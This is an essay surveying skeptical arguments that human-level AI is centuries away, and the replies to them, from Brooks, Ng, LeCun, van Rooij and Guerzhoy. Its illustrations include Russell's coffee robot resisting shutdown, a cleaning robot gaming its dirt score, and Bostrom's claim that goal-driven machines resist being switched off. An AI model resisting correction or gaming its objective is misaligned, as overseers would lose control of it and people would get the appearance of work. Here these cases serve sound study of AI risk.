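# Techno-skeptic objections to worrying about human-level AI, and the replies to them

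## What techno-skeptics claim and what they were answering

Techno-skepticism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that machines as capable as people are so hard to build that they will not arrive for a very long time, perhaps centuries, and that worrying about their dangers now is therefore a mistake. The name comes from *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book on the future of AI by Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). NDTV's *Techno-Sceptics' Objection Growing Louder* uses the word more loosely, for people who resist digital technology in general. Its suggested reading on resistance includes *Our Final Invention*, a book about AI ending the human era, which is a worry that Tegmark's techno-skeptics consider premature.

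Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual field. AI safety research is work on making AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and on keeping them under human control. Safety proponents think researchers should work on the dangers of advanced AI now. A timeline is a forecast, best stated as probabilities, of when a given level of AI will arrive. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time.

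Writers define AGI differently, and this affects the dates they predict for it. Tegmark's book defines it as a machine that can do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, require only that AI match or surpass human intelligence across a range of tasks. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay on forecasting, defines it as a system that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. A machine could meet Fisher and Severini's definition years before it met either of the others, so two people may predict very different dates while expecting much the same technology.

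### What the skeptics were answering

Predictions of runaway machine intelligence predate the dispute of the 2010s. Fisher and Severini trace them through the Singularitarians, a movement that formed in the 1980s and 1990s around the idea that accelerating technology would transform humanity beyond recognition. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, declared this "singularity" inevitable in 1983. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, later dated it to the mid-2040s. He argued that each technology eventually levels off, but its successors build on it and improve faster, so overall progress stays exponential.

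In 2009, a panel of leading AI researchers from the field's professional association, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was skeptical overall about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about any large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. Yampolskiy (2021) quotes the panel's conclusion in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

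Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the worry an academic form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine able to improve its own design might quickly become far more intelligent than people. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, and that most goals give a machine some reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Fisher and Severini credit the book with a huge influence on elite opinion about AI risk. In a 2009 paper that they discuss, Bostrom wrote that a "posthuman" future depended on current trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence proving feasible. He thought both conditions likely but neither certain. A techno-skeptic can grant that superintelligence is feasible and still say that current trends will not produce it this century.

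Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking then took the warning to a mass audience. Musk said at MIT in October 2014 that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Specialists could easily dismiss their warnings because neither man was an AI researcher.

The open letter of January 2015 was harder to dismiss on that ground. The Future of Life Institute, a small non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, announced it on 11 January, a week after holding a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January. Musk and dozens of the letter's other signatories attended the conference, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, counts more than 70 AI scientists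 and safety researchers among the first signatories. They included Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, AAAI president Tom Dietterich, and all three founders of Google DeepMind. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had commissioned the skeptical panel of 2009 as AAAI president, signed too. On 15 January Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research of the kind the letter proposed.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is milder than its reputation suggests. It opens by citing a "broad consensus" that AI research is progressing steadily, calls the potential benefits huge, and asks for research on how to reap them while avoiding pitfalls. Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015), who printed the letter under the same title in *AI Magazine*, describe this research as a joint task for several disciplines, from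 economics and law to computer security, with concrete directions "that can be pursued today". The institute's announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), cites rapid progress as the reason the work is timely, but signatories did not have to accept a date for human-level AI. A researcher who expected it in 2150 could consistently have signed if they thought useful work could start in 2015.

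Skeptics were replying to all these books and warnings, often to the more strident ones. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that malevolent AI was no concern for the next few hundred years, and a Washington think tank later gave its annual Luddite Award to the people warning about AI.

### Tegmark's three camps

Tegmark wrote *Life 3.0* after two years in the middle of this argument. The title refers to life that can redesign its own hardware as well as its software. *The Third Stage Of Life?*, an excerpt from the book, reports that many AI researchers think such life may arrive during the coming century. Tegmark sorts opinions by when, if ever, people expect superhuman AI to arrive and whether they think it would be good for humanity.

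Techno-skeptics answer the first question with "not for hundreds of years" and conclude that worrying now is silly. Tegmark's model of an eloquent techno-skeptic is Andrew Ng, then a leading machine-learning researcher at the Chinese company Baidu, who compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Digital utopians think superhuman AI likely this century and welcome it. The beneficial-AI movement, Tegmark's own camp, also thinks it possible this century, but regards a good outcome as something that safety research has to secure. (Tegmark keeps a fourth label, Luddites, for people who are sure the outcome will be bad and oppose AI altogether.)

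Tegmark's leading utopian is Larry Page, co-founder of Google. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), a paper that argues against the utopians, repeats Tegmark's account of a debate in which Page told Musk that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The paper adds that two well-known AI scientists, Richard Sutton and Jürgen Schmidhuber, hold similar views. Schmidhuber expects that humans will not remain "the crown of creation". Page and Ng would both have told Musk to stop worrying, but their reasons are hard to reconcile, since Page's assumes the arrival of human-level AI, which Ng thought too remote to plan for.

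Tegmark was a party to the dispute, and his scheme draws a blurry line between his own camp and the skeptics. In Pogue's 2015 *Scientific American* column, *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, Tegmark says that the systems people fear might exist in 20, 50 or 100 years, and that "we should think about it now". Someone who expects human-level AI in exactly 100 years could belong to either group, depending on whether they think preparation is worth the trouble.

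Fisher and Severini divide the field differently, into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. This puts digital utopians and safety proponents in the same group, as transformationalists. They defend this division by pointing out that the question of whether AGI will transform society comes before whether the transformation will help or harm. Their skeptics are a wider group than Tegmark's, since they include people who think capable AI is coming but expect it to change rather little.

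They also hold that the disagreement is fundamentally philosophical, a clash of views about history and technological change that technical knowledge cannot settle. That seems right about Kurzweil's cosmic trends but too strong about timing. Events can refute a claim that something will not happen for centuries, and the measured progress of AI systems is relevant to that claim long before the centuries have passed.

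### The case in four claims

The skeptical case is easier to test in pieces. It consists of four claims and a conclusion:

1. Distance: human-level AI is so hard that it will not arrive for many decades or centuries.
2. Prematurity: nothing useful can be done today about the dangers of such distant systems.
3. Distraction: attention to these dangers takes attention from matters that deserve it more.
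4. Slowing: worry about these dangers holds back AI research through funding, regulation or public hostility.

Conclusion: people should not spend effort now on the dangers of human-level or superhuman AI.

Few skeptics make all four claims together. *AGI skepticism*, an entry on LessWrong, a website where many safety proponents write, cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as an example of the distance claim. He doubted that human-level AI would come "in the next couple of centuries". According to the entry, skeptics usually argue that all existing AI is narrow and shows no sign of progress towards generality. Some add that talking about the risk is a dangerous waste of time, which combines the distraction claim with part of the slowing claim.

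Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and safety proponent, divides the same material among three of the six categories in his catalogue of objections. "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important" are objections about priorities, while "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" is about safety research itself. He files the closest match to the claim that worry slows research, the objection that safety work is an overhead that slows it down, under "biased objections". That classification is unfair. Researchers may well have an interest in unhindered research, but whether worry has hindered it can be checked against the record, whoever raises the point.

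The skeptics' case rests mostly on the distance claim. The prematurity claim does not follow from it, though many people treat it as if it did. The further away human-level AI is, the more likely it is that safety work can wait. But the work can wait only if safety methods will take less time to develop than the AI will take to arrive, and the distance claim gives no information about how long the methods will take. Yampolskiy makes this point in reply to the "Too Far" objection, arguing that safety mechanisms may take even longer to develop than the AI, in which case researchers should use the extra time. He adds that the probability of an earlier arrival is above zero. To get from distance to prematurity, a skeptic needs a further premise, for instance that safety methods depend on design details nobody can know yet, so that anything researchers produce now will be useless later.

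A person can be confident that human-level AI is not coming soon and still think it is a problem to worry about now. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* puts the chance of such AI by 2043 far lower than its intended readers did, but the same list of opinions that gives this estimate also calls AGI a potential existential threat that is "worth worrying about today". The example has limits, because 2043 was only twenty years off when the paper was written, and a person who was certain of a two-century wait would have less reason to worry.

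Someone can also call the worry premature without believing that human-level AI is far off. They might expect it in ten years and think that nobody can make it safe. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone with one version of this view, who accepts the risk but doubts that safe AI is achievable in theory or at least in practice.

The distraction claim is much stronger if the first two claims are true, because attention spent on superintelligence is wasted if no useful work on it is possible. Without those claims, the skeptic has to show both that the other problems deserve the attention more and that they would get it if people stopped worrying about superintelligence.

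Worrying about human-level AI could slow research even if such AI is close and the worry isn't premature. For example, a public scare could lead a legislature to cut research funds a year before human-level AI was due. Whether the slowdown would be bad, however, depends on how far off the danger is. If it is centuries away, slowing research delays useful products and adds very little safety. But if dangerous systems are close, delay may be exactly what a safety proponent wants, and the slowdown would then be a poor objection to worrying.

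A safety proponent can therefore fully accept that human-level AI is far off and still reject the skeptic's conclusion. Conceding that it may be near would weaken the skeptic's case much more, because the claim that safety work is premature would lose its main support, and the other two claims would have to outweigh whatever good the work might do.

### Three positions that are easy to confuse with it

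People other than techno-skeptics also dismiss worry about superhuman AI. One question separates each of their positions from techno-skepticism.

| Position | Question that separates it | Its answer | The techno-skeptic's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may be near and is welcome | Is superhuman AI likely this century? | Yes | No |
| Advanced AI would have no drive to dominate | Would superhuman AI be dangerous if it existed today? | Only if people built it or used it to do harm | Quite possibly |
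| Present harms matter more, whatever the timeline | Would a short timeline change your mind? | No | Yes, for the most part |

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in *Scientific American* in 2019 that people fear a machine takeover because they confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. Humans have both because our ancestors competed to survive and lived in social hierarchies, where the urge to rise was an advantage. AI systems, they argued, have no such ancestry and so no survival instinct. Their designers set their goals, and the urge to dominate will not arise unless designers include it. Zador and LeCun did take other risks seriously, including AI weapons and economic disruption.

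The standard reply uses Bostrom's point about goals. Russell put it to both men in a public online exchange soon afterwards, using the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. LeCun answered that anyone able to build such a machine would know better than to give it so crude a goal without safeguards. They therefore disagree about whether designers can specify goals and safeguards well enough for a machine more capable than they are, and that question is the same whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2300. Yampolskiy has a different worry, that someone might build a dangerous AI on purpose, which the evolutionary argument does not rule out.

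Techno-skeptics don't have to accept any of Zador and LeCun's reasoning. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) describes one group of skeptics who typically agree that superintelligence could do harm if it existed.

The present-harms position is closest to the distraction claim, and the two often appear in the same sentence. Its best-known advocates include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who object partly to the ideas behind the pursuit of AGI. Fisher and Severini report that Gebru and Torres see techno-optimism as a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics, a charge that does not depend on any forecast. A techno-skeptic who learned that human-level AI was five years away would have to give up the distance claim and most of what rests on it, but a present-harms critic could still reply that the people whom AI systems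 already harm come first.

Some people combine these positions. LessWrong lists the psychologist Steven Pinker among the skeptics of near-term AGI, and he has also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to subjugate anyone. Evidence of faster progress in AI bears only on his skepticism about near-term AGI.

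## Why human-level AI was said to be centuries away

Much of the technical case for the claim that human-level AI is far off comes from two people who built AI systems for a living. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gave his reasons in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*, a November 2014 essay on the robotics site Robohub. Andrew Ng gave similar reasons in a February 2015 interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*.

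The skeptics' reasons are much better evidence that human-level AI is very hard to build than that it is centuries away. Brooks wrote that the necessary work would take "most likely, centuries", but in his next paragraph he called the time scale "a completely open question", and he cited a study of past predictions to show that people who predict when human-level AI will arrive are guessing. Ng told Splinter that some AI might turn evil in hundreds of years, or maybe thousands, and that he didn't know. In his Quora answer *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he added that his colleagues all hoped for a breakthrough but that none of them could predict when one would come. If nobody can predict when the breakthrough will come, it might be five years away.

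Brooks and Ng list abilities that the machines of their day lacked, and they give reasons to think that ordinary progress would not supply them. More than a decade later, much of that list can be checked.

### People learn from far less data

Ng's example was translation. English-to-Chinese systems had been trained on almost all the world's parallel text (passages that exist in both languages), far more than any person could read in a lifetime. They still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that the human learning algorithm is very different, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

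This was a reasonable inference at the time. Ng wrote on Quora that almost all the economic value of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. This was a related limit, because people had to add the labels, which made suitable data scarce. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) made a similar complaint and proposed a research programme to address it. Researchers would build systems that learn to recognise handwritten characters or play the video game Frostbite from as little data as people need, and would test whether those systems could use what they had learned on other tasks. The proposed ingredients included causal models of the world and the ability to learn how to learn.

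Since then the gap in translation quality has narrowed enormously, while the gap in data has grown. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind most of today's language models, and first tested it on translation. A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on what AI implies about human learning, still describes supervised learning as the central paradigm of modern AI. If that is right, researchers overcame the shortage of labels while still using the kind of learning that Ng thought so limited.

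Ng was therefore right that the field needed new ideas, and one of the most important arrived two years after his interview. He also still seems to be right that AI doesn't learn the way people do. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes humanlike learning as out of reach for current models.

How much inefficient learning matters depends on the task. When data is plentiful, a rich company can pay for the extra training. A system that needs to read ten thousand times as much as a law student may still learn the law, and its owner can then run thousands of copies. But inefficiency can stop a system altogether on tasks with little data. A new employee picks up the habits of an unusual firm in a few weeks from a handful of examples, and a machine that cannot do this will struggle to cover nearly all the intellectual work people do.

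### Sorting images is not understanding them

In 2014 a trained network could tell whether a picture contained a cat, or whether a jet engine's temperature readings meant a part was about to fail. Brooks argued that such a network had no idea what a cat is. It did not know how cats differ from dogs, or that the two are much more like each other than like a salamander. It also could not explain how it knew something, work out what followed from it, or consider what would happen if it were false.

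As evidence that this gap would be hard to close, he cited past attempts to give machines common sense. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years, by Brooks's count, writing millions of logical sentences about how the world works. Pushpinder Singh at MIT tried to go faster with Open Mind Common Sense, a website where the public typed in everyday facts. His software extracted millions of relationships from them. Researchers found both collections useful, but neither had led to a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

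A language model of 2026 can compare cats, dogs and salamanders, justify the comparison using anatomy and ancestry, and discuss what would follow if cats laid eggs, although nobody typed in those answers as logical sentences. In hindsight, Cyc showed that common sense is hard to write down by hand, but Brooks was wrong to take it as evidence that common sense would be hard for a machine to acquire by any method.

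Many critics deny that such answers amount to understanding. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that stitch words together by probability. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), by Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto, restates skeptical arguments in terms of the theory of computation. It treats the phrase as a comparison with n-gram models, simple programs that predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding ones. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length, so if language models worked the same way, they could never reach human level. Guerzhoy considers the comparison arguably fair early in training but less accurate as training time and data increase.

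Others say that words learned only from other words have no meaning for the machine. This objection is close to what Brooks called the symbol grounding problem, and he said researchers had known about that problem for decades without making much progress. Guerzhoy classes one version, the claim that training on ungrounded language cannot in principle lead to meaning, as a "category error" argument, a type that is hard to state formally. The claim may be true, but if a system without meaning could still give every answer that an understanding person would give, the lack of meaning would not delay any ability that people hope for or fear.

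Brooks's argument about explanation is stronger. A language model will readily generate an explanation of how it reached an answer, but the explanation may be plausible and still have little connection to the computation that produced the answer.

### Machines have no intentions

Brooks also argued that deep learning gives a machine no intent, goals or wants. He thought the Roomba was perhaps the robot with the most volition, because most others repeated a fixed routine or had a human operator making second-by-second decisions. A Roomba came out on schedule, navigated around rearranged furniture and avoided stairs. When it detected dirt rattling in its suction system, it circled the spot until the noise dropped below a set threshold. Yet it did not know that humans or houses exist, and it treated a person in its path like any other obstacle.

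Developers have since built systems that have goals in a practical sense. An AI agent told to find the fault that crashes a program can break the job into steps, notice when a step fails and try something else. It may not want anything in the way a person does. Ng told Splinter that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience or consciousness, and such agents do not show that they were wrong. But an agent can keep working towards a goal without feelings, as even the Roomba did when it circled until the noise stopped without knowing what dirt was.

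Intentions mattered to Brooks because he assumed that a dangerous AI must be malevolent. He wrote that to be evil towards humans, a machine would need an intent to do something and an understanding of human goals, motivations and behaviour. Stuart Russell replies to arguments of this kind that a machine can be dangerous without malice if it is very good at achieving the wrong goal. In his example, a robot resists being switched off because it has to fetch the coffee.

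The textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has an example that fits the Roomba even better. Suppose a designer scores a cleaning robot by how much dirt it picks up. The robot can score very well by repeatedly sucking up the same dirt and dumping it back on the floor. This requires no malice. The designer wanted a clean floor but scored the robot on something slightly different, and a cleverer robot would exploit the difference better. Russell thinks this problem is general. The goals people write down usually cover only some of the things they care about, and a system that pursues such a goal hard enough will often push the rest to extremes, because nothing in the goal counts against doing so.

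Russell's reply removes malice from Brooks's requirements but doesn't address the others. A badly instructed vacuum cleaner is only a nuisance unless it can defeat people's attempts to correct it, and Brooks could still argue that machines don't know enough about the world and human behaviour to do that. This would have been a better argument than the one he made, but it would depend entirely on what machines can do, and that is what has changed most since 2014. He also required "dexterous hands and/or other tools", a requirement that a system meets if it can use computer networks, spend money and hire people.

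### More computing power will not close the gap

Brooks did not expect faster computers to help much. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before Russ Tedrake at MIT and others got one to land on a branch, which birds do all the time. The advance came from mathematical work on problems such as stall, in which a wing suddenly loses lift. Extra computing power helped mainly by improving the researchers' software tools. Brooks thought researchers would likewise need to understand a great deal to build intelligence, and that each ability a malevolent AI required was much harder than landing on a branch.

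Unlike with flight, researchers built machines that converse without first working out the equations of conversation. They trained larger networks on more text with more computing power, and the networks picked up abilities that nobody had programmed into them. The "scaling laws" published in 2020 describe how steadily a language model's prediction errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow. Guerzhoy describes this work as one of the hypotheses that today's skeptics are trying to refute or moderate.

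Brooks claimed that Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, would not *by itself* bring human-level AI. He may well be right, since AI's progress in language also required the transformer and enormous amounts of text. But this is a weak basis for a forecast of centuries, because researchers can buy more computing power and look for new ideas at the same time.

The aircraft comparison also raises a problem for his conclusion. Aircraft crossed oceans and bombed cities decades before one landed on a branch. If AI develops the same way, it could be enormously useful or dangerous while still failing at things any bird can do.

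Brooks also questioned whether brains are computers at all. He wrote that the pioneers of computing took human clerks and neurons as their models, and that later scientists reversed the metaphor and described brains as computers. He wanted to see a simulation of a simple worm's brain produce all the worm's behaviour before he would believe that anyone might simulate the human cortex within 50 years. He also cited the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who thought that science was decades or centuries from fully understanding the deep principles of the brain.

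Jordan's estimate is the closest thing in the essay to a basis for "centuries", but it applies only if people must understand the brain before they can build human-level AI. The worm is a fair test of plans to build it by copying a brain. But language models are not copies of brains, and their developers have not had to wait for neuroscience.

### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun makes the narrower objection that large language models are not a path to human-level AI, and recent progress has not refuted it. In a 2022 paper he proposed an alternative built around a world model, an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen next and what its own actions would change. Guerzhoy interprets the argument as having two premises, that human-level language requires a world model and that language models do not have one.

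To see what would settle this, it helps to know what sort of obstacle LeCun has in mind. Guerzhoy distinguishes five that skeptics appeal to:

- No computer could do the task at all.
- A computer could do it, but only in an impossibly long time.
- A program for it exists, but a language model could not learn it from a feasible amount of data.
- A language model could not represent the necessary mechanism, however much data it had.
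- The task is not a computational process in the first place.

Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's argument as one about learning. Mathematicians have shown that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, so a network could in principle contain a world model. LeCun doubts that training on text would ever produce one. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many skeptical arguments rest on this doubt, including some that seem at first to be about what machines can do in principle.

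Experiments could therefore support or undermine LeCun's claim. Developers already train models on images, sound and video as well as text, so a limit on what text can teach might not apply to the newest systems. But *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* argues that the way current models learn is missing something, whatever data they learn from. It proposes a design that would combine learning from observation with learning from action, switching between the two according to signals the system generates itself. People and animals switch between watching and trying in roughly this way, while a language model mostly learns from data its developers have chosen.

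Even if LeCun is right, his argument gives little support to the claim that human-level AI is centuries away. He predicts that language models will fail to reach it, and he is working on another method that he hopes will succeed. Someone could agree with everything he says about language models and still expect human-level AI within twenty years.

### Robots and physical skill

The skeptics' doubts have held up best in robotics. Brooks described Baxter, a factory robot that his company Rethink Robotics sold in 2014. A person trained Baxter to do a task, which it then repeated. It had a little common sense. If it was moving a part to a box and found its hand empty, it didn't finish the motion, and if it bumped into someone, it stopped and backed off. But it did not connect the person in its way with the person who trained it.

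Brooks considered combining a robot like this with a system that has broad knowledge, such as IBM's question-answering program Watson. He said no one was really trying to do this because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. Researchers are now trying, using models trained on language and images to direct robot arms so that a robot can act on a spoken request it has not heard before.

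Moving well in an untidy house remains much harder for AI than talking about it. "Embodied AI" is AI that acts through a physical body. According to Robohub, a 2026 report from AI100, a long-running study of the field based at Stanford, lists it among the most inspiring open grand challenges. Ng's point about data helps explain the difficulty. Although people have written down an enormous amount of what they think, little of it records what their fingers feel when, for example, a jar lid sticks. A company that wants such data has to collect it with robots and human operators, or generate it in a simulator that gets some of the physics wrong.

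How far this supports the skeptics depends on what they mean by human-level AI. If they mean AI that can do nearly all human *intellectual* work, a machine could qualify without being able to load a dishwasher. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* uses a broader definition, which requires AI to do nearly all human work at human cost or less, and clumsy robots are enough to show that AI has not met it.

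Brooks forecast that with spectacular luck we would have AI "with the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years, or by 2044. That may yet look reasonable for household robots, but it already looks badly wrong for software that writes, plans and programs.

### An attempted proof of intractability

All these reasons leave open the possibility that better learning methods will succeed. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and colleagues including Guest claim to rule this out. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person can exist. But they claim to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

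The thought experiment involves an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw examples of human behaviour at will, each pairing a situation *s* with something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented. Each situation is a string of *n* zeros and ones, so *n* measures how complicated the situations can be. For each situation, a subset *B_s* of all possible behaviours *B* counts as human-like.

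Ingenia's task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program *A*, no longer than some limit *K*, that satisfies

Pr[ *A*(*s*) is in *B_s* ] ≥ |*B_s*| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. The fraction on the right is how often it would do so by guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which it has to beat guessing. The margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d*. If half of all behaviours are human-like, *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², the program has to act in a human-like way 50.01 per cent of the time. Ingenia doesn't need to succeed on every attempt, as long as its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1/*n^d* for some fixed *d*.

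The paper makes the task this easy on purpose. It argues that if even this task is intractable, a real engineer with messy data and higher standards has no hope. A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. If the time grows as 2^*n*, for example, a case with *n* = 100 takes about 10^30 steps.

The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a fast method for one problem would also give a fast method for another problem already known to be hard. The hard problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples from some source, each a string of *n* zeros and ones with a label of 0 or 1, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of limited size predicts the label perfectly, or no program of that size does meaningfully better than a coin toss. You have to say which. The cases could hardly be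 more different, yet Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and feed its examples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
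4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, at least one attempt will very probably find something better than chance, and if none exists, there is nothing to find. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent capacity such as language or reasoning. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say that rigorous tests will expose their errors. They also argue that modelling human abilities one at a time wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the parts and join them would be a fast way to build the whole.

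### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy answered the proof within months in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He objects that the reduction concerns a different problem from the one in the original paper's main claim. In the informal description of AI-by-Learning, the examples come from human behaviour, but in the proof they can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 2 depends on this wider range of sources, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance have no connection with human behaviour.

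The proof, then, establishes that no method can learn quickly from *every* such source. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. A source might generate its labels with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards. A learning method could fail on that source and still do well on human behaviour, which is full of structure. Chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The blogger segyges similarly objects in *counting arguments and ai* that people do not pick the problems they want solved at random from all possible problems, and that the ones they pick tend to resemble one another.

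Guerzhoy shows how serious the proof's error is by applying it to a different task. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels", every step of the proof still goes through, so learning to classify ImageNet should be intractable too. A defender could answer that ImageNet is just a small case, since van Rooij and colleagues allow that very simple situations may be manageable. But this answer does not apply to Guerzhoy's other example, learning whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. The same substitution would imply that this task is intractable, yet it stays easy however large the picture is.

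The objection also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's. Clean data makes the task easier, but having to handle any source at all could make it far harder.

One possible defence of the proof is that the sources are not completely arbitrary, because a computer has to be able to sample them efficiently. Guerzhoy reports that the paper and van Rooij herself treat this restriction as significant. He replies that it excludes far too little, since it still allows sources full of strings that no person would be likely to produce.

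A more promising defence would start from the range of human thought. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that people can deal with an unbounded variety of situations, and a person with pen and paper can carry out very complicated procedures. Perhaps some human behaviour is as hard to learn as a hash function. Guerzhoy thinks someone could try to build a proof on this idea, but it is far from obvious that people can execute every algorithm, and the unlearnable behaviour would also have to be interesting. For example, no machine can learn to predict the messages of someone who encrypts them with a secret random key, but that would not count as a failure of AI.

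A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to pick up some patterns more easily than others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias that suits natural images. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a bias that suits human behaviour in general, but he argues that no one has proved that such a bias doesn't exist.

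He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable by learning, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable. They have good reason to say this, since a run of impressive results doesn't prove that more will follow.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds a more general reason to doubt such arguments. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing such creatures is intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened here, or most hardness results rest on a false assumption, that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check). This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' broader statement that there is no way to automate the creation of minds, but it does not fully answer the theorem, because evolution did not work by studying samples of human behaviour.

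Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue, on different grounds, that AGI is mathematically impossible by any method. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they say that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and that a machine would have to cope with "non-ergodic" environments, in which averages over the past are a poor guide to the future. They dismiss rising benchmark scores, saying that test questions leak into the training data, some tests are badly made, and developers optimise for the tests.

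Those are real weaknesses in benchmarks and a good reason to distrust any single score. But the main argument seems to prove too much, because people also act in environments they cannot model completely. They manage with rough models that they revise when things go wrong. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine cannot do the same.

### Which of the reasons survive

Some of these reasons were predictions about what learning systems could not learn, and those predictions have proved wrong. Brooks and Ng described the machines of 2014 accurately but mistook some temporary limits for deep ones. Machines did not need people to write down common sense, the shortage of labelled data did not hold them back for long, and they can now compare concepts, reason about counterfactuals and pursue a goal through many steps.

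Other reasons are true, or may well be, but someone who worries about dangerous AI can accept all of them. People do learn from far less data than machines do. Machines may have no feelings or malice, and neuroscientists may be centuries from understanding the brain. Even a sound version of van Rooij and colleagues' theorem would mostly be compatible with that worry, because it is about resembling people. Chess programs beat every human player with moves no human would choose, and a machine that planned and wrote software in an equally unhuman way could still do great harm.

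The reasons that remain open concern capability. They are whether systems like today's can learn a reliable model of the world and master an unfamiliar job from a few examples, and whether robots can become as deft as people. These questions matter for danger because a machine with serious gaps in such abilities would be easier to correct or contain. They also give skeptics decent grounds for saying that today's methods won't produce human-level AI. To show that it is centuries away, skeptics would also have to show that researchers will be very slow to find better methods, and neither Brooks nor Ng offered evidence of that.

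## What forecasts and expert surveys show about timing

For evidence about timing, Brooks turned to the record of past predictions, which is long and mostly embarrassing.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, 95 of which gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The years varied widely, and gaps of fifty years were common. But a suspicious number of predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, including 21 of the 62 that the paper counts as expert and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already proved wrong followed much the same pattern.

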